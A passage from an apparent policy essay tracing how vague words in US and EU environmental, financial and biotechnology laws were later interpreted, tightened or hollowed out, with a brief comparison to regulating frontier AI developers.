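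McNollgast's tests mostly support Randolph's account. He spoke before the vote, to senators who could have withdrawn their support if he had misdescribed the bargain. Representative James Florio, the House sponsor, gave a similar but more detailed account, but his speech is less reliable evidence because he gave it when the text could no longer be changed.

Rubin then applied the ordinary common law rule. If a company can prove that there is a reasonable way to divide the harm, it pays only for its part. Otherwise, it is liable for all the harm. This burden of proof decided most of the later cases, because companies had mixed their waste and kept poor records. In *O'Neil v. Picillo* (1989), over a Rhode Island pig farm, workers had dug up about 10,000 barrels, and no more than 400 had potentially traceable markings. The state could firmly link ten barrels to one company. An appeals court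 still held that company liable, with others, for all the cleanup costs that earlier settlements had not covered. The judges noted that companies rarely escaped joint liability, since Congress had meant them "to bear the cost of the uncertainty".

Several things led the courts to fill this gap with the stricter reading. They could borrow an established rule that the sponsors had pointed to. Joint liability also served the law's obvious purpose of making polluters pay. And the government had a financial reason to sue, regardless of its enthusiasm for regulation. Ronald Reagan's Justice Department argued for the strict reading in *Chem-Dyne* because each company that escaped liability left the fund with a larger bill. In the asbestos case, by contrast, the people who would benefit from a ban were scattered, and most didn't know they would benefit.

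When Congress amended the law in 1986, it left the rule to the courts but softened its effects. Companies that had contributed little waste could settle early, and those that paid too much could sue the others. The Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Act Reauthorization* describes complaints in the 1990s about the cost of the litigation, but none of the main House bills would have repealed the system outright.

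The Supreme Court accepted Rubin's approach in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009) and made it easier for companies to use. Two railroads owned part of a polluted site in California. The trial judge multiplied their share of the land (19%) by the share of the time that they leased it out (45%) and the share of the pollution due to the chemicals spilled there (66%), which gave about 6%. He added half again to allow for error and charged them 9%. The justices upheld this rough estimate. They also ruled for Shell on another phrase that Congress had left undefined. Shell had sold the chemicals and knew that some would spill on delivery, but the justices held that it had not "arranged for" their disposal because it never intended the spills.

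Industry's allies thus dropped their opposition to parts of the bill in exchange for a deletion that won them much less than they hoped. A sponsor who tried this today would take a bigger risk, because judges now pay less attention to legislators' speeches. The cross-reference would be safer because it is part of the text.

### A clear rule: the Delaney clause

Congress tried the opposite approach in 1958, when it required companies to show that food additives were safe before using them. James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led an inquiry into chemicals in food, insisted on adding a sentence that bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any additive found "to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Officials thought the general safety rule was enough, but Delaney did not want to leave the matter to them.

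The clause has no threshold, so a tiny risk counts as much as a large one. This caused few problems while laboratories could detect only relatively large amounts and had tested few chemicals. In the 1980s the FDA tried to allow two dyes in cosmetics and drugs under a matching clause on colorings. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 9 million for one dye and 1 in 19 billion for the other. In 1987 an appeals court agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled that the agency had to ban the dyes.

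Officials found some ways around the clause. The FDA decided, and a court agreed, that it did not apply to an additive that was harmless itself but contained traces of a carcinogen. The agency could also delay. It banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because of tumors in rats, but allowed it in food until January 2025, when it acted on a petition from consumer groups. The agency said the evidence did not show a danger to people, but the clause required the ban. The clear rule did not make the agency act quickly, but it left officials with no legal grounds to refuse once someone petitioned.

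Congress had to intervene when the rule led to a result voters disliked. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, after tests on rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead.

In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause, after a court refused to let the EPA ignore small risks from them as well. No House member voted against the change. The new standard is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which is about as vague as "unreasonable risk". But a residue is illegal unless the EPA has set a limit that meets the standard. Congress also gave the agency ten years to check all of the more than 9,000 existing limits. The EPA checked nearly all of them on time, and decided to revoke about 3,200 and change another 1,200.

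## What happened to vague financial laws?

Congress has left important terms vague in financial laws since the 1930s. Courts and regulators built the American ban on insider trading from one such term. Another was supposed to bring dangerous insurers and lenders under federal supervision after the 2008 crisis, but today it covers none of them.

### The anti-fraud clause of 1934

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes it unlawful to use any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" when buying or selling a security, in breach of rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes to protect investors. Thomas Corcoran, one of the drafters, told a House committee that this meant "Thou shalt not devise any other cunning devices." The drafters wanted to catch tricks that nobody had invented yet, so they used a general term, as a law might say "vehicle" instead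 of listing every type. The clause also explicitly gives the SEC the power to fill in the details.

The SEC wrote its main rule under the clause in 1942, after hearing that a company president was buying out shareholders by telling them that business was bad when profits were about to rise sharply. In 1946 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let investors sue under the rule, although the clause doesn't mention private suits. The SEC extended the rule to insider trading in 1961, in a case against a broker who had sold shares after a director told him privately that the company was cutting its dividend. In 1968 an appeals court applied the rule to employees of a mining company who had bought shares before the company announced a rich ore discovery in Ontario.

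The same act has a precise rule about insiders. Directors, officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a company must hand over any profit they make by buying and selling its shares within a six-month period. An executive who buys before good news and waits seven months to sell owes nothing under that rule, and neither does a friend she tips off. The precise rule still applies, but prosecutors bring insider trading cases under the general one.

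In 1975 Justice William Rehnquist described the private suits under the clause as "a judicial oak which has grown from little more than a legislative acorn". The Supreme Court sometimes narrowed the clause, as in 1980, when it overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the targets of planned takeovers from documents he was printing and bought their shares. The court ruled that he owed the sellers no duty. In 1997 it widened the clause again to cover a lawyer who traded on the secret plans of his firm's client. Congress raised the penalties for insider trading in 1984 and 1988 but left the offence undefined both times.

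### "Strong inference"

By the 1990s, companies and accounting firms were complaining that lawyers filed fraud suits under section 10(b) whenever a share price fell, hoping for a quick settlement. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. An investor who sues must now state specific facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant, roughly speaking, intended to deceive. Judges apply this test before the investor can demand the company's internal documents, so how strong an inference they require decides many cases.

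Suppose a chief executive says that sales are healthy, sells $5 million of her own shares, and a month later announces that sales have collapsed. The federal appeals court in New York had long accepted that investors could raise a strong inference of fraudulent intent by showing that an executive had a motive and an opportunity to lie. Under that test, her share sale might be enough. On a stricter reading, investors would need facts showing that she knew the truth or deliberately ignored it, such as a report she had read. They would have to learn about that report without seeing the company's files.

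The Senate voted to write the New York court's test into the bill. The committee that reconciled the two chambers' versions kept the court's phrase, "strong inference", but removed the test and said in its report that it did not intend to adopt the court's case law. President Bill Clinton vetoed the bill, objecting that it raised the standard too high. Before the Senate voted on the veto, Christopher Dodd, a Democratic sponsor, assured his colleagues that the standard was still the New York court's. The Senate overrode the veto by 68 votes to 30, two more than it needed.

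Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders*, use this history to argue that legislators write some laws to support inconsistent readings, so that both sides can keep claiming victory while judges disagree. Judges have rules for finding one meaning in unclear text, but legislators and lobbyists know those rules and can draft around them, for example by filling the record with contradictory statements. Ambiguity would not help them strike bargains if judges could reliably find one meaning anyway.

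The article proposes a way to test whether legislators or judges usually prevail. The Supreme Court rarely interprets the same words twice, and there are too few appeals courts for statistics, but trial judges may write many opinions on the same new phrase before a higher court binds them. If their readings quickly converge, the judges have prevailed, and if the readings stay scattered, the drafters have. With enough opinions, researchers can also check whether a judge's workload, political affiliation or earlier career predicts the judge's reading. "Strong inference" suits the test because trial judges interpreted it often and the compromise behind it was deliberate.

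Differing interpretations by judges would be weaker evidence that Congress made the phrase ambiguous on purpose than this suggests. The phrase is ambiguous, but the word "strong" is also vague, and judges would probably have disagreed about how much evidence is strong even if all of Congress had agreed on everything else.

Congress wanted a uniform standard, but the appeals courts adopted different ones. The Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007) describes "disarray among the circuit courts". The appeals court in New York kept its motive-and-opportunity test, the one for the western states required evidence of something close to deliberate wrongdoing, and others settled in between.

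The Supreme Court resolved the question in 2007, eleven and a half years after the override. Justice Ginsburg (2007), in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.*, wrote for the majority that an inference of fraud must be "at least as compelling as any opposing inference". A judge therefore compares the guilty explanation with the innocent one and sides with the investor if they are equally compelling. Justice Scalia wanted judges to side with the company in that case. He argued that if a jade falcon were stolen from a room that only two people could enter, there would be no strong inference that a particular one of them took it.

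The Supreme Court's test was stricter than the lower court's but looser than the one many companies had hoped for. When the lower court applied the new test in 2008, it again ruled for the shareholders. The justices declined to decide whether recklessness meets the law's state-of-mind requirement, so part of the original disagreement remained unresolved.

Dodd gave his assurance before a vote that would have failed if three senators had switched sides, so this is one of the better cases for the claim that open wording helps a law pass. Still, some of the 68 senators who voted to override the veto might have done so even if the text had kept the Senate's clear test.

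### The Volcker rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was Congress's main response to the financial crisis. Section 619 of the act bars banks from proprietary trading, which means making short-term bets with their own money. It is known as the Volcker rule after Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who proposed it.

Congress had to exempt ordinary dealing. A bank that acts as a market maker buys bonds from customers who want to sell and holds them until other customers want to buy. Section 619 allows this if the trading is designed not to exceed the "reasonably expected near term demands" of customers. Suppose a bank holds $200 million of one company's bonds and expects to sell $150 million of them to customers within a month. The other $50 million could be a bet on the price, or a reserve in case a pension fund wants to buy more. Whether the law allows the bank to hold it depends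 on the bank's own forecast and on how long "near term" lasts.

The words were probably vague more because the line is hard to draw than because a bargain required it. When sponsors needed a particular vote, they agreed to a specific numerical exception. For example, Scott Brown, a Republican senator, obtained permission for banks to invest up to 3% of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds.

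Five agencies had to write the Volcker Rule regulations together. Congress wanted them by October 2011, but the agencies finished in December 2013. The proposal drew more than 18,000 comments. Most were short form letters from members of the public who supported the rule, while banks and their trade groups wrote many of the long technical ones. According to GlobalCapital's *Banks Press For Broader Volcker Exemption*, the industry argued that a strict exemption for hedging (trades that offset a risk) would make it harder for banks to protect themselves. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades in London that it had described as hedging, which weakened that argument, and the final text required a closer link between a hedge and a specific risk. The final text was about 70 pages long, with more than 800 pages of explanation, although Volcker had said he would have preferred a four-page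 bill.

The agencies began loosening the Volcker Rule within five years. In 2018 they proposed dropping its presumption that short-term trades were forbidden (WilmerHale, 2018). They also proposed defining proprietary trading by accounting categories. Bankers objected that this might cover the safe assets they keep for emergencies (Risk.net, *Regulators rethink Volcker overhaul to solve accounting glitch*), and the agencies left the definition out of the final version.

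Two of the agencies approved that version in August 2019, as Protiviti's *FDIC and OCC Approve Volcker Rule Overhaul* (2019) reported, and the other three followed by October. It reserved the heaviest compliance duties for banks with more than $20 billion in trading assets. Under it, supervisors presume that a trading desk meets the vague "reasonably expected near term demands" test if the desk stays within limits that the bank has set with customer demand in mind. Supervisors can challenge the presumption, but the bank now makes the first estimate of what its customers will want. In 2020 the agencies also loosened the limits on funds, for example by letting banks invest in venture capital funds.

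Congress amended the law once, in 2018, to exempt most banks with under $10 billion in assets. It left the vague phrase unchanged because the agencies could alter its effect without a vote in Congress.

The law was weakened, but its ban has held where it is clearest. The large banks closed or sold the separate desks that traded only for their own profit, and those desks have not reopened. Where the ban is less clear, because a bet is hard to tell from an inventory of bonds, regulators have gradually accepted the banks' own account of what they are doing.

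### Threats to "financial stability"

In 2008 the government rescued the insurer AIG, which did not face the federal supervision that applies to banks. Dodd-Frank therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main financial regulators chaired by the treasury secretary. The council can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Congress told the council to consider ten listed factors, such as debt and size, and any other "risk-related factors" it thinks appropriate. A designation needs two thirds of the votes, including the secretary's.

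The council designated AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and another insurer, MetLife, in December 2014. MetLife had submitted more than 21,000 pages of material and met the council's staff 12 times. The council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife, which then sued.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer called the key phrase "open to numerous interpretations". She did not need to choose one, because the council had published its own in 2012 guidance. In that guidance, the council promised to assess a company's vulnerability to distress, and defined a threat as one severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. Collyer accepted MetLife's argument that the council had departed from both commitments without admitting it. She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation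 would cost MetLife, although cost isn't among the factors that Congress listed. She rescinded the designation.

The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in 2018, and the council had released the other three companies by the end of that year. GE Capital had earned its release by selling $272 billion of assets and cutting its short-term borrowing by 86%. Prudential, by contrast, had grown, and the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes the public evidence for releasing it as heavily redacted or at odds with the conclusion. The Federal Reserve had proposed stricter standards for designated companies but never finalized them, so none of the four had to meet them.

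Since then, each administration has rewritten the guidance:

| Guidance | President | What counts as a threat | Conditions for designating a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | "Significant" damage to the economy | A three-stage review |
| 2019 | Trump | "Severe" damage | Try regulating the activity first, then weigh costs and benefits |
| 2023 | Biden | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | Neither condition from 2019 |
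| 2026 (proposed) | Trump | "Severe" damage | Both 2019 conditions, after identifying steps that could remove the threat |

In its 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026), the council openly describes its threshold as higher than the one from 2023, though the statutory words are the same. It also argues that undue regulatory burdens on companies could slow economic growth, and that slow growth could threaten financial stability. The council now uses a phrase that Congress wrote to bring companies under supervision as a reason to look for rules to remove.

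The proposal was still unfinished in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). In September the council voted only on its budget and minutes, as Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reported. The House passed a bill by voice vote in February that would make the council consider alternatives before it designates a company, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. ThinkAdvisor (2026) noted that the bill could help the biggest life insurers avoid Federal Reserve supervision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) praised it as a source of stability and predictability.

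The guidance may matter less than these fights suggest. There is no public record of the council starting to consider any company since 2014, even during the Biden years, when the secretary wanted the power to be easier to use. The inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators reported in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The auditors accepted the explanation that there had been no company to discuss, and suggested changing the charter.

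Perhaps no such company is dangerous any more, though the largest have generally grown since 2018. The Research Service thinks the history supports another explanation, that designation proved politically untenable. With only four companies on the list, each could complain that the council had singled it out. The power meets the test for hollowing out because it is still in the statute and its sponsors promised that it would prevent another AIG, but it constrains nobody.

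### Who sues, and who pays

| Open words | Who can enforce them | Who faces them | How the meaning moved | Did Congress come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive device" (1934) | The SEC, prosecutors and investors | Anyone who trades | Much stricter, with some retreats | Yes, to raise penalties |
| "Strong inference" (1995) | Judges, in suits by investors | Investors who sue companies | To a middle position | Not on these words |
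| "Near term demands" (2010) | Five agencies | Mostly a few large banks | Looser | Only to exempt small banks |
| "Financial stability" (2010) | One council | Four companies, then none | Looser, then unused | Not yet |

Private suits kept the first two phrases in use whoever was president. An SEC chairman who disliked insider trading cases could bring fewer of them, but he could not stop investors from suing over other frauds, and those suits gave judges regular chances to interpret the words. The other phrases went unused once officials lost interest, because private parties had little power to enforce them. Nobody can sue a bank simply for breaking the Volcker rule. A company that the council designates has 30 days to go to court, but the act gives no similar right to someone who thinks the council has overlooked a danger.

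The terms also affected different people. Section 10(b) applies to millions of traders, few of whom expect to commit fraud, so for decades no industry had much reason to fight it. When companies did organize against the suits, they faced organized opposition from investors' lawyers, and the phrase's meaning ended up between the two sides' positions. The Dodd-Frank terms affected large banks and insurers every day, and those companies had no opponent of similar size.

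We can't separate these two explanations with four cases, because the laws that only agencies could enforce also fell on a concentrated industry. Dodd-Frank offers a useful comparison, though, because it let the same council designate systems that process payments and trades, on criteria about as open-ended as "financial stability". The council designated eight in 2012, and all eight are still on the list. Only agencies enforce these designations, and the operators are few and well funded, but they had little reason to fight. They kept their existing regulators, the new duties resembled the old ones, and they gained access to accounts and loans at the Federal Reserve. The insurers, by contrast, faced a new federal supervisor in a business that states had always regulated.

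Dodd-Frank protected bank supervision somewhat better by setting a numerical threshold. It automatically imposed stricter standards on bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets, so no treasury secretary could end them by redefining a word. Opponents had to get Congress to change the law, and in 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The largest banks still have to meet stricter standards, while insurers of similar size do not.

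Industry money does not explain every outcome. Chemical companies were also well funded, yet they lost the argument over joint liability under Superfund, where the government had cleanup costs to recover. Frontier developers look more like the insurers. They are few and rich, they would face an open-ended duty every day, and the officials in charge would have no costs to recover. Private suits would also help less than they did under section 10(b), where cheated investors had losses to sue over. The EU has nonetheless borrowed the financial regulators' term "systemic risk" for its rules on the most capable AI models.

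## What happened to vague biotechnology laws?

The environmental and financial laws mostly covered activities that legislators already knew, but in biotechnology, scientists invented new techniques after the laws were written. Only the American food disclosure law is a clear example of strategic ambiguity. The other cases show what happened to broad or unclear words when the technology changed but the text did not.

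| Law | What the words left open | Who filled the gap | Direction | Did the legislature come back to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickey-Wicker amendment (1996) | Whether "research" on stem cells includes the earlier destruction of an embryo | The health department's lawyers, then an appeals court | Looser | Renews the same words every year |
| Bioengineered food disclosure law (2016) | Whether refined sugar and oil "contain" modified genetic material | The agriculture department, then an appeals court | Looser in 2018, stricter in 2025 | No |
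| EU directive on modified organisms (2001) | Whether an exemption for "mutagenesis" covers gene editing | The Court of Justice | Stricter | Yes, 8 years after the ruling, to loosen it |
| No new US safety statute (1977–78) | Whether old laws on pests, drugs and chemicals cover engineered organisms | Three agencies | Mixed | Only to require food labels |

### The Dickey-Wicker amendment

The Dickey-Wicker amendment is a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a spending bill. It applies to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for much of American medical research. The rider bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed". Its sponsors, the Republican congressmen Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, first got it into law in January 1996. They mainly wanted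 to stop President Clinton from following a 1994 report that recommended federal funding for some embryo research.

In 1998 researchers at the University of Wisconsin, working without HHS money, produced a lasting supply of embryonic stem cells, which can develop into nearly any type of cell in the body. Scientists have to destroy an embryo to obtain these cells, but the cells then keep dividing, so other laboratories can use them for years. The rider clearly barred the NIH from paying to obtain the cells this way. It was less clear whether the NIH could pay a different scientist to study them.

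The department's general counsel, Harriet Rabb, decided that it could. The rider defined an embryo as a kind of "organism". In *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Rabb (1999) argued that a stem cell is not an organism because it can't carry out all the functions of life or grow into a person. She added that a senator had recently asked a panel of scientists and ethicists whether stem cells are organisms, and everyone who gave an opinion had said no.

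Dickey and dozens of colleagues in Congress (1999) protested within a month. They argued that the first half of the rider bars a single act, "the creation" of embryos, and that Congress would have barred "the destruction" of embryos if it had wanted the second half to be as narrow. Congress had instead barred "research in which" embryos are destroyed, and they took this to include any project that depended on the destruction. In a reply signed by Secretary Donna Shalala, HHS (1999) insisted that the ban did not extend to research before or after the destruction.

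Three presidents then based different policies on the same wording. Under Clinton, the NIH wrote guidelines for stem cell grants but awarded none before he left office. In 2001 George W. Bush limited funding to about 60 existing cell lines. In 2009 Barack Obama dropped that limit and added ethical conditions, such as the written consent of the fertility patients who donated the embryos.

Two scientists who worked only with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the Obama policy. They could sue because they competed for the same grants. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth agreed with their reading of the rider and froze the funding. In Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future*, Harvard stem cell researcher Doug Melton said this "never ever occurred to me as a possibility".

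In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), the D.C. Circuit reversed Lamberth by two votes to one. Judge Douglas Ginsburg found the text ambiguous because "research" can mean either one project or a long process. Under *Chevron* deference, the court therefore had to accept any reasonable reading by the NIH. He thought the grammar supported the agency. The rider refers to research "in which" embryos "are" destroyed, and a ban on using cells from embryos destroyed earlier would more naturally say "for which" and "were". Congress had also renewed the rider every year, knowing that the government was funding stem cell research.

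Judge Karen Henderson dissented and accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu". She considered research a connected series of steps, in this case starting with the destruction of an embryo. She thought Congress chose a broad word in 1996 because it knew so little about the field. The government also won the final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012).

The rider did what its sponsors wanted in 1996, and the NIH still can't pay anyone to destroy an embryo. But it didn't block funding for stem cell research, because the department interpreted it as allowing work on the cells once the embryo had been destroyed. The gap was probably an accident at first, although Henderson noted that the 1994 report had mentioned isolating stem cells. After 1999 it was widely known. Dickey's side could have closed it by adding a phrase such as "or research using cells taken from a destroyed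 embryo", but never got one into law. Supporters of the research couldn't change the law either. Congress passed bills to expand the funding in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both.

The history of this rider suggests that expiry dates, which some reformers favor as a way to make Congress reconsider laws, may achieve little. Congress has renewed the rider for about thirty years, and each time legislators could avoid a fight by copying the previous year's text. According to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), by ERLC, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, both chambers kept it in their bills for 2026.

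The rider limits what the government may pay for but does not require it to pay for anything. An administration that dislikes stem cell research can therefore cut the grants without reinterpreting the rider. In January, NIH (2026) asked the public where newer methods could replace embryonic stem cells, and it stopped approving new cell lines during the review. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) reported that in April Wicker, now a senator, and other members of Congress asked NIH to halt the use of the cells, which the rider had not done in the thirty years since Wicker first sponsored it.

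### The bioengineered food law

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, to take effect in July 2016. Food companies wanted Congress to override it. In March 2016 the Senate took up a bill that would have blocked state labelling laws and made disclosure voluntary, but it got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed. Pat Roberts, a Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, then negotiated a compromise, which got 63 votes in July. It blocked the state laws immediately and required companies to disclose "bioengineered" food under rules that the Department of Agriculture would write.

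The compromise defined bioengineered food as food that "contains genetic material" modified in a laboratory in ways not possible through breeding or in nature. It was unclear whether this covered refined ingredients. Farmers grow almost all American sugar beets from modified seed, but refining removes nearly all the DNA from the sugar. The same is true of soybean and canola oil. Before the vote, the FDA advised senators that the definition would not cover soybean oil, while the Department of Agriculture's general counsel told Stabenow that his department would have the authority to include refined foods. Each side could therefore vote for the same text with an official opinion supporting its reading, much like blocs A and B.

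The defeat in March is some evidence that a clearer bill would have failed. But the July bill also made disclosure mandatory, and by then Vermont's law was in force, which put more pressure on the companies' allies to settle. Nobody can tell how many of the 63 votes depended on the definition.

The department published its rule in December 2018, and it became mandatory in 2022. The rule treated a food as containing no modified genetic material if a test couldn't detect any, so a company could leave the disclosure off beet sugar if it kept records showing that refining removed any detectable material. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule* recounts that a group of retailers and consumer advocates sued in 2020 and lost on this point in the trial court. The American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar beet associations joined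 the case to defend the rule.

In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (October 31, 2025), all three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the Agriculture Department's exemption for foods whose modified material is undetectable. The department had treated "undetectable" as "absent", but the judges read the statutory definition to cover foods with modified material that a test misses. FDLI's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* explains that they let the department keep the word "bioengineered" over the plaintiffs' objections. They also told the trial judge to strike down, for the future, the provisions that let companies disclose only through a QR code or a text message.

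The department may still be able to exempt sugar under a separate clause, which tells it to decide how much of a bioengineered substance a food may contain before it counts as bioengineered. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) quotes the judges' explanation that a food below such a limit would still meet the broad definition and would escape disclosure only because of the limit. Even after *Loper Bright*, judges give an agency more discretion where Congress has explicitly told it to set an amount, but the department would have to choose a limit and defend it.

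The old rule stayed in force while the case went back to the trial court, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). By 2026, ten years after the vote, the question the senators left open still had no final answer, and the department was working on a new rule, as Mondaq's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* reported.

Whether the law was hollowed out depends on which sponsor's promises count. Stabenow had used the department's letter to assure critics that the law could cover refined foods, and for years it did not. Roberts had promised the food industry a national rule it could accept, and he delivered one. The risks were also less equal than in the invented bargain, where A and B both gambled on the same phrase. The companies' allies got a clear ban on state labels that took effect immediately, while the supporters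 of labelling had to gamble for what they wanted most, and got an unclear duty that took more than five years to become mandatory.

### The EU directive and gene editing

A European directive of 2001 requires a safety assessment and official approval before anyone plants or sells a genetically modified organism. It defines one as an organism whose genetic material someone has altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". This wording is broad enough to include techniques that nobody had yet invented. The directive then exempts organisms made by "mutagenesis", causing mutations without adding foreign genes. Since the 1930s, plant breeders had produced thousands of crop varieties this way, by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the few useful mutants, and legislators didn't want to start regulating them.

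About a decade later, scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A breeder can use it to cause one particular mutation instead of thousands of random ones. This is mutagenesis in the ordinary sense, so companies hoped the exemption would cover it. A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, argued it did not, and a French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

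The court ruled for the farmers in July 2018, although its adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had recommended a reading closer to the companies'. The judges relied on a recital in the directive, under which the law should not apply to conventionally used techniques with a long safety record. Gene editing had no such record in 2001, so the judges held that the exemption did not cover it.

Canfil's trial with the satellite treaty suggested that lawyers usually apply a general term to a new thing that fits it. Gene editing fitted the general term "mutagenesis", but the judges read the exemption more narrowly because of its purpose, which was stated in a recital. Many legislators may have barely noticed that recital in 2001, but it determined how Europe regulated gene-edited crops for a decade.

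Under the ruling, breeders could sell a plant with a mutation caused by radiation, but needed approval for a plant with the identical mutation made by CRISPR, even though no laboratory test could distinguish the two. In November 2019 national governments asked the Commission for a study, which concluded in 2021 that the old rules were not fit for purpose. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023.

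The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on June 17, uses numbers where the directive used a general word. A gene-edited plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one, or "category 1", if it meets these conditions:

- Each inserted or substituted stretch of DNA is at most 20 nucleotides long (nucleotides are the "letters" of DNA). Deletions can be any length.
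- No protein-coding sequence has more than three such changes.
- The whole plant has no more than 20 changes for each set of chromosomes.

Maize has two sets of chromosomes, so it can have up to 40 changes, while bread wheat has six sets and can have up to 120. Longer insertions are allowed if the DNA comes from a plant that breeders could have crossed with the crop. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however small the change.

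Category 1 plants are exempt from the rules on modified organisms, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the plants. Other gene-edited plants still need approval. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and applies from July 17, 2028, almost exactly ten years after the ruling. Until then the old law governs every gene-edited plant, and the Commission has to write several detailed rules.

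Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the EU's new rules on gene-edited plants the most radical change to its regulation of modified organisms in three decades. Legislators kept the 2001 definition of a modified organism. Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of the change, complains that edited plants are still modified organisms in law, but most are exempt from the duties that used to come with that status. Keeping the definition probably made agreement easier, because legislators did not also have to argue about crops that contain foreign genes.

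England inherited the same directive and replaced it for gene-edited plants with a 2023 act. The act's test is whether traditional breeding or natural processes could have produced the plant's features, with no 20-nucleotide limit. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) reports that the High Court has let a challenge to the detailed English rules go ahead, partly because the minister had not required labels.

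### What happens when no new law passes?

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an engineered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1976 the NIH published safety guidelines, but they bound only researchers with federal grants, so companies could ignore them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some of the work at Harvard and MIT and then passed its own rules.

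Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Most would have extended the NIH's guidelines to private laboratories and let a regulator fill in the details later. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted the regulator to be an independent commission and wanted to let cities and states set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers preferred the existing health department and tighter limits on local rules. Universities lobbied for a single national standard because they feared more ordinances like the one in Cambridge. New experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were less dangerous than people had feared. Kennedy gave up on his bill in late 1977, and neither chamber voted on any of the proposals.

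Biotechnology is one of the few cases where historians have studied bills that failed. The sponsors had already left the technical requirements open, but the bills still failed. People disagreed about who would interpret the requirements and whether states could set stricter ones, and vague wording does little to hide such disagreements. The drop in public alarm may have mattered more than either dispute.

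Companies mostly followed the NIH's guidelines voluntarily. As these companies prepared to sell engineered products, the Reagan administration chose not to ask Congress for a new law. In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture under existing laws. Its premise was that engineered products did not need their own law because their risks resembled those of ordinary products. The agencies then had to fit new organisms into the categories in those laws.

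| Old category | What the agency applied it to | How well it fitted |
|---|---|---|
| "Plant pest" (1957) | Engineered crops | Only if the developer used a pest or its DNA |
| "Pesticide" (1947) | Insecticide that a crop makes in its own cells | Fairly well |
| "Generally recognized as safe" (1958) | Food from engineered crops | Companies judge their own products and consult the FDA voluntarily |
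| "Drug" (1938) | DNA inserted into a salmon | The FDA approved the fish in 2015, about 20 years after the developer first applied |

The plant pest category shows the weakness of this approach most clearly. Early developers usually carried new genes into a crop with a soil bacterium that causes plant tumors. The bacterium is a pest, so the Department of Agriculture could regulate the crop. Scotts, a lawn care company, later shot genes into Kentucky bluegrass with a gene gun and used no DNA from pests. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority over the grass under its pest rules, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the grass was. The grass tolerated the same weedkiller as many of the crops the department did regulate.

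In 2020, the U.S. Department of Agriculture tried to revise its test for regulating genetically engineered plants with a rule that looked at a plant's new traits, but a federal judge struck the rule down in December 2024, which restored the old test. An agency can't easily fix a category that Congress wrote for another purpose.

Old legal terms could also help the industry. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an inventor could patent a living bacterium engineered to break down oil, because it was a "manufacture" or "composition of matter", terms that came from the patent law of 1793. By the time companies were selling products, a general law therefore protected their inventions, while the safety rules depended on whether a plant contained DNA from a pest.

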